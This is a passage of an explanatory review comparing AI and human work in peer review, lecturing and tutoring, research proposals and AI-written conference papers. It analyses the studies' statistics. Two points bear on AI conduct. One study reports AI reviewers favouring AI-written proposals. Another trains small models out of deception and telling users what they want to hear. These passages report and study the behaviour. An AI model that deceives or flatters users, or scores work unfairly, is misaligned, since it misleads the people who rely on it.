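| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 30.3% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% | – |

The top-rated human is a demanding comparison because that person is the best of about three referees, picked by a scientist who had already rated everyone's criticisms. GPT-5.2 did as well as or better than the lowest-rated referee in 73.4% of evaluations.

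GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong or unclear nearly twice as often as the top-rated human's (13.8% against 7.7%). Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, or making too much of minor issues. The gap between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human is only just statistically significant, though, and the ratings behind it are somewhat noisy. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed about its correctness 86% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because most criticisms were correct. Kim and colleagues report two statistics that correct for this in different ways, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa is only 0.28, while Gwet's AC1, which they prefer for such lopsided ratings, is 0.82.

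### Why a preference and an item-by-item check can disagree

In the table, GPT-5.2 had a larger share of fully positive criticisms than the top-rated human, but the scientists judged the human's report better in slightly more than half of their evaluations.

The number of criticisms probably explains much of this. Kim and colleagues allowed the AI reviewers at most five criticisms per paper and set no limit for the humans. By their totals, the top-rated human made about ten criticisms per report, five of them fully positive, while GPT-5.2 made about four, with between two and three fully positive. So an author would have got about twice as many good points from the human, even though a smaller share of the human's points were good.

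The limit may also have raised the AI's percentages. A reviewer limited to five criticisms has a reason to leave out trivial ones, while a human referee may finish with a list of typos, which lowers the average without making the report worse. The percentages might have been different if the humans had also had to choose their five best points. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the AI, and for an overall judgment it probably was.

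The comparison also depends on how much harm a wrong criticism does. Suppose that a fully positive criticism is worth one point to an author, a wrong one costs *w* points, and all others are worth nothing. On the figures in the table, the average criticism is then worth

- 0.482 − 0.077*w* from the top-rated human, and
- 0.600 − 0.138*w* from GPT-5.2.

These are equal when *w* is about 1.9. So if a wrong criticism harms an author more than about twice as much as a good one helps, the human does better even per criticism. This is plausible, since an author can easily lose a week on an analysis that a mistaken referee demanded. The "fully positive" rate treats a wrong criticism and a harmless remark about a typo as equally useless, but someone who judges the whole report can mark it down for the wrong criticism.

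The two methods can also disagree in the other direction, when a judge prefers a report because they haven't noticed its errors. Checking takes time, and the scientists spent more than four hours on each evaluation of a paper's reviews, with the manuscript to hand. Someone comparing two reports mostly notices how much each covers, how clearly it is written and how confident it sounds. This is less of a problem in the law study, where a professor can usually spot a mistake about contracts in a 90-word answer. It is a serious problem for a long report on an unfamiliar paper, so King and Worthington were right to check the reports' claims as well as count wins.

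King and Worthington's check favoured the AI, though, while Kim and colleagues' check favoured the best human. Several differences between the studies could explain this. King and Worthington used a newer model, and they compared it with all of their paid reviewers rather than with the best of three. They also checked claims against the manuscript, which can catch a misread table but may miss what specialists are better placed to notice, such as a criticism that is wrong because the AI doesn't know how a subfield normally works.

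Neither method shows what happens when AI replaces a whole panel of referees. In the *Nature* study, 21% of the pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% for humans. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the points the human referees had picked out, but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms. About a quarter of what the AI reviewers raised was new, and most of that was correct. Adding one AI report to two human ones would therefore give an editor some valid points with little loss of variety, but three AI reports would repeat each other a good deal, even if each won its own blind comparison.

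## Lectures and teaching, measured by ratings and by learning

A lecture takes far longer to judge than a 90-word answer, so researchers can't easily have experts compare thousands of pairs of lectures. They can instead ask listeners how good a lecture was, or test what the listeners learned. Asking is easier, but the answers can be badly misleading.

### The parts of a lecture

A lecturer does at least four jobs: choosing the content, organizing it with suitable examples, delivering it with a certain voice and pace, and responding to the students. For example, a historian might explain the powers of a Roman tribune again when half the students look confused.

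AI systems can now do some version of each job, but most experiments test only one or two, often the ones that need the least scholarship. For example, if an AI voice reads a professor's script, the experiment tests only delivery.

### How a system produces a lecture

*Humans and AI writing lectures together*, by Stöckl, Willaert and Rudisch-Sommer, describes a tool that handles every part of a lecture except responding to the audience. A teacher enters a topic, the students' level and what they already know. A language model then drafts an outline, writes a script from it and divides the script into slides with bullet points and pictures. A digital presenter, whose face and voice the teacher has picked, delivers the script. The teacher can make changes at any point. Twelve experienced educators tried the tool. Most found that it made the work faster and said they would use it, but only a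 few thought it would improve their lectures.

Other systems start from the lecturer's existing slides. In *Transforming Higher Education with AI-Powered Video Lectures*, Zhang (2025) gave a set of slides to Google's Gemini with a one-line request for an in-depth voice script. Amazon Polly, a text-to-speech program, read the script aloud at a chosen speed, and PowerPoint added the audio to the slides. One slide, from an ethics lecture for computing students, had a short caption, posters for *United 93* and *Star Trek II*, and the logo of Australia's broadband network. Gemini explained how each picture could illustrate utilitarianism, from the passengers who fought the hijackers to the public benefits of fast internet. That is impressive, but the lecturer had already chosen the topic, the order and the examples.

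For *Comparing human-made and AI-generated teaching videos* (2025), Netland, von Dzengelevski and colleagues left more of the content to AI. ChatGPT wrote scripts on four topics in operations management, two image generators supplied the pictures, and another program turned a single photo of each teacher into a talking avatar. The staff checked the scripts for errors and threw out unsuitable pictures, such as images of surgeons generated when they asked for "operations". Each video took three or four hours to make on average, compared with at least 16 for the human-made ones. The tools dated from early 2023, so a current system would probably need less help.

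Some systems also take questions. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome*, used a platform that lectures in a synthetic voice and lets the student interrupt. *Generative Lecture* (2025) describes a similar system that adds an AI copy of the instructor to an existing lecture video. Besides answering questions, a good lecturer notices students who are lost but keep quiet.

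Universities have already used AI lecturers in classes. Times Higher Education reported on a course at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which AI characters, including Albert Einstein, taught 30-minute segments between lectures by a human teacher. Academics chose the sources, and the AI turned them into a script to suit each character.

### AI lectures against human ones

Four experiments compared students' test scores after AI and human versions of the same lecture. One of them, *Voice Cloning Using AI vs Traditional Audio Recording for Prerecorded Courses* (Gavoille, Subtil and Nourredine, 2026), used a program to imitate the teacher's own voice.

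| Experiment | What AI supplied | Learners | Length | Test results, AI against human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netland and colleagues | Script, pictures, voice and presenter | 447 paid online participants | Four videos of about 3 minutes | 1.23 against 1.24 correct answers out of 3 |
| Zhang | Script and voice | 171 students, compared with 102 from the semester before | Videos of 5 to 9 minutes | No significant difference on any of four quizzes |
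| Gavoille and colleagues | Voice | 88 medical students | Four lectures of about 10 minutes | 51.2 against 51.8 out of 100 |
| Qin and colleagues | Voice and answers to questions | 140 undergraduates, in three groups | Two modules of a course | AI higher by 12.8 percentage points |

Netland and colleagues come closest to testing AI's content. Each participant watched two AI videos and two human ones, and the sample was large enough to show that exam scores for the two kinds probably differ by no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers chose exam questions that both versions of a video answered. This is fair to both versions, but it means the exam couldn't detect whether one had left out something important.

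Participants who said they already knew the topics scored slightly worse than the others, so either the exam or their self-reports can't have been very reliable. The analysis also excluded more than half of the original participants because they gave incomplete answers or failed attention checks. The videos covered topics on which the internet already offers plenty of agreed information, as Netland writes in *When AI took over my teaching videos*, so a lecture on a disputed question would be a harder test.

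Zhang's conclusion that the AI videos performed as well as the human ones doesn't follow from the four quizzes, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. On one quiz, the average fell from 2.25 out of 3 in the human semester to 2.09 in the AI semester, a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations. That is enough to move an average student down to roughly the 34th percentile, but with 37 students in the AI group it wasn't statistically significant. Two of the other averages rose, so there is no sign of consistent harm either. To show that the AI videos were at least not much worse, Zhang would have needed a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one thing is worse than another by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Showing that they were equally good would take an equivalence test, which limits the difference in both directions. The two semesters also had different students,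 who weren't randomly assigned.

Gavoille and colleagues did randomize students, and kept the slides and script identical, so their trial isolates the effect of the voice. But only 50 of the 88 students took a test, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The cloned voice probably does little harm, but the trial could have missed a loss of a few points. On questions that asked students to apply what they had learned to a research article, the AI group averaged 47.0 and the other group 51.5, not a significant difference.

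In a study by Qin and colleagues, students taught by AI got about two more questions right on a 16-question test straight after the lesson than students taught in person by a senior instructor. This isn't a clear win for AI, because the AI used the instructor's own slides and script, although the platform can write scripts itself. The AI also let students set their own pace, which they can't do in a lecture hall.

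A third group, which watched recorded lectures at their own pace and had a separate chatbot for questions, helps distinguish between these explanations. In the results table, this group beat the live class by 11.2 points, nearly as much as the AI group did, but the text gives 11.2 points as the AI group's lead over this group. If the table is right, most of the benefit came from something the AI lecture shared with an ordinary recording, and self-pacing is the obvious candidate.

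Smaller studies mostly found that short AI videos teach about as well as human ones, but they add little evidence. *Learning Gain and User Experience of AI Avatar–Based and Human-Presented Explainer Videos* detected no difference, but had only 13 participants. *Educational impact and cost efficiency of AI-enhanced videos in pediatric surgery training* reports that students scored 5 to 9 percentage points higher with AI-enhanced videos, but the study was not fully randomized. In *Comparing teacher-made and AI-assisted teaching videos for thyroid eye disease*, the two versions did about equally well, but the gains had disappeared in both groups a week later. Equal results matter little if neither video produces lasting learning, and most of these experiments tested people on the same day.

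Someone also checked the AI's facts before students saw the videos. *Verified, not generated* (2026) points out that researchers in such experiments control what the videos say, whereas the accuracy of AI material varies in everyday use. The results therefore apply to AI lectures that a specialist has approved.

In *Can the current trends of AI handle a full course of mathematics?*, Alsayyad and Kadhem (2025) let the humans and the AI choose their own content, and the humans did better. The two mathematics lecturers and GPT-4o each wrote a syllabus and a presentation on limits, a basic idea in calculus. About 30 people, mostly mathematics teachers, lecturers and graduate students, rated the work without knowing who had written it. They gave the human presentation 4.07 out of 5 and the AI's 3.63, with the widest gap on flow. Half of them thought the AI's syllabus served the aims of the course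 better, and 37% thought the human one did, but they rated the human syllabus higher for logical order.

The same raters preferred the lecturers' answers on 12 of 16 student questions and the AI's on only one, while the law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' about three times in four. The mathematics lecturers were answering questions from their own teaching and had no stated time limit, and GPT-4o is a weaker model. The blinding was also imperfect, because the human work always carried the label A and some raters were friends of the lecturers and might have recognised the lecturers' style.

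None of these experiments tested a full lecture by a distinguished lecturer, and as of December 2026 no published randomized study seems to have done so. The human presenter was usually a competent teacher reading a script for a few minutes, a format in which even an outstanding lecturer could show little of their skill.

### Why audiences are poor judges of lectures

A simpler test would be to play an AI lecture and a professor's lecture to an audience and ask them which was better. Two classic experiments suggest that their answer would be a poor measure of what they learned.

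In the early 1970s, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture to psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers who trained others in their professions. They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an expert on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him speak about game theory in the education of doctors. They coached him to be warm, funny and confident, and to fill the lecture with double talk, invented words and contradictions. They reported in *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973) that the audience rated him well, as did two more groups who watched a recording, and that nobody spotted the hoax.

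The experiment had no genuine lecture for comparison and no test of learning, so it can't show how much ratings usually depend on style. It does show that educated people can enjoy an empty lecture on a subject they don't know and believe they learned something. This is a particular worry with AI because models can write fluent text with very little content. Lucas Poy found that most sentences in his cheaper AI essay on Argentine labour history could equally have been about Chile or Italy. Such a text could become a popular lecture if it were read in a pleasant synthetic voice.

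Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, did test what students learned. They randomly split introductory physics students at Harvard into two groups for two consecutive classes. Each group had one class in which the instructor gave a polished lecture and solved the example problems, and one in which students had to attempt the problems together before the instructor explained the solutions. Both methods used the same slides and handouts. The study was completed by 149 students.

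After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test. Another member of the team had written the test from a list of learning objectives without seeing the slides, and the instructors didn't see the test. Students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active class, but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test.

Deslauriers and colleagues think a smooth explanation makes the material feel easy, and students mistake that feeling for learning. Struggling with a problem feels like failure even when it helps. Of 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes more disjointed than the lecture. The researchers warn that a "superstar lecturer" could make students feel they were learning so much that they would choose the lectures over a method that taught them more.

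Students don't always make this mistake. The medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they learned more from active sessions. But in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. Experience may explain the difference, since Deslauriers and colleagues also found that students who knew more physics were better at judging their own learning. If so, beginners are the least reliable judges of how much they have learned, and that includes Dr. Fox's listeners, who were professionals but new to game theory.

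Both experiments involved human teachers, but ratings of AI lectures have the same problem. Netland and colleagues' participants rated the AI videos 0.23 standard deviations lower than the human ones but learned about as much from them. Across all the videos, a person's rating and exam score were practically uncorrelated (−0.02). In Zhang's survey, 91% of the 56 students who replied preferred the AI format to live lectures or human videos, yet the quiz scores showed no clear benefit.

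Ratings also reflect things unrelated to teaching. Early reactions to the AI lecturers in Hong Kong suggested that students preferred the younger and more conventionally attractive ones, and a designer can make any AI lecturer look that way. Donald Patterson found that students preferred AI videos personalised for them to generic ones by a human. A human could have personalised the videos too, but students were only asked to imagine that option. Patterson warns that preference isn't the same as learning.

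A rating is still the right measure of whether people enjoy a lecture, and enjoyment matters for a public talk that nobody has to attend.

### A physics lesson at home and one in class

Two of Deslauriers's co-authors, Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, later led one of the best-known comparisons of AI and human teaching. According to Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), 194 students in a physics course for life scientists took part in autumn 2023. In one week, half worked with an AI tutor at home while the others attended an active class with an instructor, and the groups swapped the next week.

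This is a stronger comparison than an ordinary lecture, because the class used methods that the teaching team had refined over years. Students scored an average of 4.4 on a test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. In the preliminary analysis, the gain from the AI lesson was about twice the gain from the class, which implies an average score of about 2.8 before the lesson (4.4 − 2.8 = 1.6 and 3.6 − 2.8 = 0.8). Students also reported feeling more engaged and motivated with the AI.

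But the two lessons differed in more than the teacher. With the AI, students worked alone at home, took as long as they liked over each step, and got an answer to every question. In class, the instructor had to divide their attention among the group and keep the lesson moving. Miller thinks the AI tutor's biggest advantage may be that it suited both students with a strong background, who can get bored in class, and those who struggle to keep up. A human tutor working one-on-one would have much the same advantage.

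To separate the effect of the teacher from that of the format, the researchers would have needed a third group, in which human experts taught one student at a time through the same chat window. Surgeons have run trials closer to this, because they often teach by watching a trainee practise. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools four studies of simulated surgery, with a total of 268 participants. Trainees with an AI tutor improved slightly more than those with an expert, but the reviewers had low certainty in the result, and correcting someone's hand movements is very different from lecturing.

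The Harvard tutor also relied heavily on human work. Kestin's team wrote detailed instructions for each lesson and built a structure to keep the AI accurate and on course. The AI taught a lesson that expert teachers had planned, as in Qin and colleagues' study.

### Adding an AI tutor to a course

Larger trials test whether students do better when a course includes AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys experiments from 2023 to 2026 and notes that all of them compared students who had AI with students who didn't. A good result could mean that the AI teaches well, or just that some extra help is better than none.

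The trials reported in 2026 had mixed results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, and that stronger students gained the most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found only small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools that used the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor. Students rarely opened the tutor, and the gains were similar to those from the site without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses at a US university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

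Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found nearly the opposite. They encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students, and randomly assigned classes to start immediately or wait a term. The trial covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. The instructors built practice tutors, role-play exercises and coaches that asked questions before giving answers. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Course evaluations showed no significant change, so a university that relied on them would have missed the improvement.

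Li and colleagues argue that their trial succeeded where others had failed because the instructors were in charge. The trial did not test this explanation, since every AI class used tools that its own instructor had designed. To test it, researchers would have to compare such classes with others given a standard tutor. The explanation is plausible, because a student who can get answers from a general chatbot has less reason to work them out, and many of the instructors designed their tools to prevent that. It would also fit the good result from the teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone.

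## Research ideas and proposals, before and after they are carried out

Several teams have compared AI with experts at finding research ideas and planning how to test them. These plans suit blind comparison because they are short, but nobody yet knows which of them would work.

### Plans for eight physics projects

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) compared plans for eight projects. Without using AI, experts wrote a title, a background paragraph and a goal for each project. One project was about whether merging black holes tend to lie in denser regions of the universe, and another was about predicting when a laser would leave debris on a ceramic surface.

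A graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan. A student from outside the field gave the same material to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek with a fixed prompt, and kept each model's first answer. In total there were 8 human proposals and 24 AI proposals. Each had to be under 300 words and follow the same template, with one sentence on the background, one on the goal, and at most five steps with a time for each. ChatGPT corrected the spelling and grammar of the human proposals so that mistakes wouldn't reveal that a person had written them.

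Four faculty members and senior postdocs scored all 32 proposals without knowing who had written them. So did two newer AI models, which Liu and colleagues ran at their highest reasoning setting. The rubric gave one to five points each for the clarity of the plan, how well the methods suited the goal, the planning of tools and resources, and the realism of the timeline, including how it handled risks. Two more AI runs served as checks.

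| Reviewer | Average for human proposals | Average for AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 3.47 | 4.41 |
| Codex 5.5 Pro (check: scored before guessing authorship) | 3.50 | 4.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (check: smaller model) | 3.72 | 4.24 |

The human reviewers' two averages are almost identical, but this is weak evidence that the plans were equally good. There were only eight human proposals, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.59, so the human average is uncertain by about half a point either way. The human proposal on black holes, which scored only 2.4, also lowered the average. Without it, the human average would have been about 3.7. The human reviewers preferred the human plan on five of the eight projects.

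The AI's lead over the human plan was largest where the human plan was weakest. The correlation between the lead and the human score was −0.95, mostly because the lead is the AI score minus the human score, so it falls as the human score rises unless the AI score rises too. If the AI plans had scored the same on every project, the correlation would have been −1. The AI plans therefore seem to have been about equally good from project to project, while the human ones varied a lot. An expert could beat the AI with a careful plan or lose badly with a thin one.

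One of the projects the human won asked whether a certain kind of field could have driven inflation, the rapid expansion of the early universe. The human plan described an internship of 12 to 16 weeks. The AI plans allowed 12 to 20 months, and ChatGPT's plan named the journal and the conference where the results would appear. The human plan looks more realistic, but nobody had told the models that the project was an internship.

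The comparison group was also fairly junior, and 300 words is too short to include much of what makes a real grant application strong. But the AI models dated from mid-2025 and mostly ran on free or cheap plans, so current ones would probably do better. The study tested only planning, since a human had supplied every idea.

### How reviewers guessed the author

The human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. But there were three times as many AI proposals, so on average a reviewer would have labelled about six human proposals and five AI ones as human. The "human" label was therefore right only about half the time.

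They suspected AI when a proposal:

- looked "too clean" or followed a rigid five-step pattern;
- cited no papers;
- gave unrealistic or round-number timelines;
- listed irrelevant methods and tools, or used machine-learning buzzwords.

They suspected a human when it:

- cited papers by author and year;
- used odd jargon, such as "donuts" and "blobs";
- kept to a narrow, feasible aim;
- said "we", or mentioned something that only an insider would.

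Some of these cues were poor. The template itself asked for up to five steps, and reviewers sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. One guessed AI because they had "already selected two humans". The insider cue may also have let reviewers recognise some colleagues' work, since all four had co-written the study and a reference to a particular telescope project could suggest a writer's institute.

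Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro identified all 32 authors correctly, using much the same cues more consistently.

### Why the AI reviewers preferred AI proposals

Liu and colleagues call the AI reviewers' preference a bias. It doesn't seem to depend on recognising AI work, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to identify a third of the AI proposals as AI-written and still scored them about half a point higher on average. The two main AI reviewers didn't favour their own company's model either. Both gave their highest scores to ChatGPT's proposals, which the human reviewers liked least.

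These two reviewers scored the AI proposals about 1.2 points higher on clarity and on tools and resources, but only about two-thirds of a point higher on methods and on feasibility. So the AI proposals' lead was largest on the qualities that a writer can supply without knowing much physics.

That fits the charge of bias, but the study can't show which panel was right, because it didn't compare the scores with how the projects turned out. The human reviewers guessed who had written each proposal before they scored it, so they may have marked down those they thought were written by AI. The rubric also gives full marks for a logical sequence of steps and a precise list of datasets and software, and the AI reviewers may have applied it more literally. The researchers could have separated style from content by having the human proposals rewritten in the AI's style, as King and Worthington did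 with referee reports.

The AI reviewers preferred the AI plans on all eight projects, while the human panel preferred them on three. A funder that replaced its human panel with AI reviewers would therefore make very different choices, even if the AI reviewers were right.

Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, found a similar preference for proposals that people wrote with AI's help. Student teams wrote 70 one-page proposals, about half of them with AI. Human reviewers saw almost no difference in quality, but GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals higher, although its scores were closer to the human ones overall than those of any other AI judge in the study. The teams that used AI and those that didn't mostly worked on different questions, so it is hard to say whether AI helped. This matters less for comparing the judges, because the humans and the AI judges scored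 the same proposals.

### Ideas that looked more novel

In an earlier experiment, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked AI for the idea itself. They worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and asked for new ways of prompting language models on seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving mathematical reasoning.

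Forty-nine researchers each wrote up one idea, spending five and a half hours on average. Each received $300 and the chance of a $1,000 bonus. The AI system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched for relevant papers and generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then ranked them in a tournament of paired comparisons and entered the best. A language model rewrote every proposal, human or AI, in the same style. In a small test, experts could tell the rewritten human and AI proposals apart only half the time, the same as by guessing.

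In 298 blind reviews, 79 researchers gave the AI ideas higher average scores than the human ideas for novelty (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10) and excitement (5.19 against 4.55). The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but neither that difference nor the difference in overall score was statistically significant.

The contest favoured the AI in two ways. It entered the best of about 200 ideas, while 37 of the 49 humans came up with theirs on the spot. On average, the humans placed their idea in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on, so the AI's best ideas were compared with fairly ordinary human ones. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer, and when law professors compared answers, the longer ones tended to win.

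The reviewers didn't agree much either. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether the groups agreed on which ideas ranked among the best and worst. They agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best AI judge matched the reviewers 53% of the time. Enough reviews can still reveal a real difference between two averages, but a single idea's score was a poor guide to its quality.

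Novelty is particularly hard to judge because a reviewer has to know what others have already done. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents copied or borrowed heavily from earlier papers, and those papers' authors confirmed it. The 12 included two of the four sample proposals that Si and colleagues had published.

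This casts doubt on the novelty scores, but it doesn't show that AI copies more than people do. The experts didn't check human proposals the same way, and an author may be quick to agree that somebody has borrowed from their paper. A close resemblance can also come from rediscovery. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that models without a literature search produced ideas very similar to papers from the previous three months, which were probably too recent to be in their training data.

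### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

To find out which ideas were good, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid 43 researchers to carry them out. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a human or an AI had thought of it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and each wrote a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the papers and code.

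The table shows average scores out of 10 for the 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas in this study. The "effectiveness" score was a prediction before the work was done and a judgment of the results afterwards.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
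| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria before the ideas were carried out, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every criterion, which is good evidence that they lost their lead. The evidence that they ended up worse is weak. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas finished significantly ahead on everything in the table except novelty, but if each idea counts once, which is the safer method, none of the final differences is significant.

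Luck may also have exaggerated the fall. The 24 AI ideas first averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the 2024 study. The 19 human ideas started a little below the full human average of 5.10. When scores are this noisy, a group that starts unusually high tends to score lower the second time, even if nothing else changes. But measured from the full 2024 averages, the AI ideas still lost about 1.4 points on effectiveness and the human ideas about 0.3.

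Poor execution doesn't seem to explain why the AI ideas lost. Reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. The researchers who worked on AI ideas spent somewhat less time on them (94 hours against 113) but knew their topics slightly better.

### Why the ranking changed

Some AI proposals had earned credit for work that was unlikely to be done. One suggested having native speakers and cultural experts assess a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. Researchers dropped human evaluations in this way from six AI ideas and no human ideas. Another AI proposal called for a dataset that turned out not to exist. But when Si and colleagues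 left out those six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, so these changes explain only a little of the drop.

The bigger change was in what reviewers had to judge. When they read proposals, they often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". In the 2024 study, overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and almost not at all with feasibility (0.10). After the experiments were run, reviewers could see that an AI method for making chatbots more empathetic hardly improved on simply asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements, which they had mostly overlooked in the proposals.

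Reviewers can judge a plan only on how plausible it is until the study is finished and they can see what it found. Language models are good at writing plausible text, so judging plans probably overrates them more than it does researchers, who often know from experience that an attractive method tends to fail.

Human ideas kept most of their average score after they were carried out, but reviewers' scores for individual proposals did little to predict which would succeed. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, so a funding panel that chose the highest-scoring proposals from either group would have done little better than one that chose at random.

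In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took 45 pairs of competing NLP methods from published papers and asked five experts to predict which method in each pair had performed better. The majority was right on 22 pairs, about what would be expected by chance. Individual experts agreed with their majority 75% of the time, which is weak evidence of a shared sense of what works, because five people guessing at random would do so 69% of the time.

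A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 29 of the 45 right. It beat the experts by only seven pairs, and the 45 pairs were deliberately hard. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts didn't attempt, the model was right 77% of the time, so it had clearly learned something. It also got 64% right on unpublished ideas from the execution study. Ordinary models did no better than chance in this test, though *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites other work in which they beat chance.

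### Letting results decide

Carrying out every idea is the more reliable test, and AI agents have made it much cheaper in fields where experiments can run on a computer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) looked for ways to train small language models out of unwanted behaviours, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had all published on at least one of the behaviours and had up to eight hours each. They also had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on the same problems, and scored every method on benchmarks.

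The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted ideas, taking an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. This is the opposite of the result in the execution study, which used a model two years older and had reviewers judge the work.

But the agents could see their scores and try again, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. A few rounds of testing might have fixed some of these ideas. The AI's figure also benefited from being the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison between AI and human ideas.

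A second experiment in the same study was fairer. The researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Agents in both groups could read the literature, test methods and revise them, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that an expert's choice of starting point no longer adds much on a problem with a clear score and experiments that are easy to run. It doesn't show that the human ideas were worthless, because the agents could drop them if something else worked better. The researchers had still chosen the problems and the benchmarks.

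## AI-written papers sent to peer review

Several teams have had AI write whole papers and submitted them to machine-learning conferences, which publish much of the field's most important work. This tests whether AI can pass the same peer review as human researchers. Most of the papers went to workshops, which are smaller meetings held alongside a conference for shorter, more preliminary work.

### How the AI Scientist makes a paper

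The best known of these systems is the AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers. It passes work between existing language models, such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, and runs the code they write. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe how the second version goes from a topic to a manuscript:

1. It writes research proposals on the topic and searches a database of papers to see whether anyone has already done the same thing.
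2. It writes code for an experiment and runs it. If the code crashes, it tries to fix it, and if the code works, it tries to improve it. Several attempts run at once and branch into a tree, and a language model picks the best branch to continue from.
3. It repeats this search in four stages: a simple prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which change or remove one part of a method to see whether that part matters.
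4. A model that can read images checks the figures for faults such as missing legends.
5. A model writes the paper, then revises it and trims it to the page limit.

People made choices between these steps. For its test, the team had the system propose about twenty ideas, then changed the prompt to favour practical uses and got about twenty more. The team chose three of these ideas, had the system carry out each one several times from different random starting points, and submitted the best manuscript for each.

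Nobody edited the code, results or text. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is fair, but that judgment is also a large part of what an expert contributes to a paper. The team wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review, and they say they did not try to measure how often it does.

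### Three submissions to a workshop

The three papers went to a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The workshop, which received 43 papers in all, welcomes negative results, so a failed idea could still make a good submission. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that AI had written some of the papers but not which ones.

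Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists the scores out of 10. The first paper got 6, 7 and 6, the second 3, 7 and 4, and the third 3, 3 and 3. Only the first paper, which averaged 6.33, scored above the average acceptance threshold. It ranked in roughly the top 45% of submissions.
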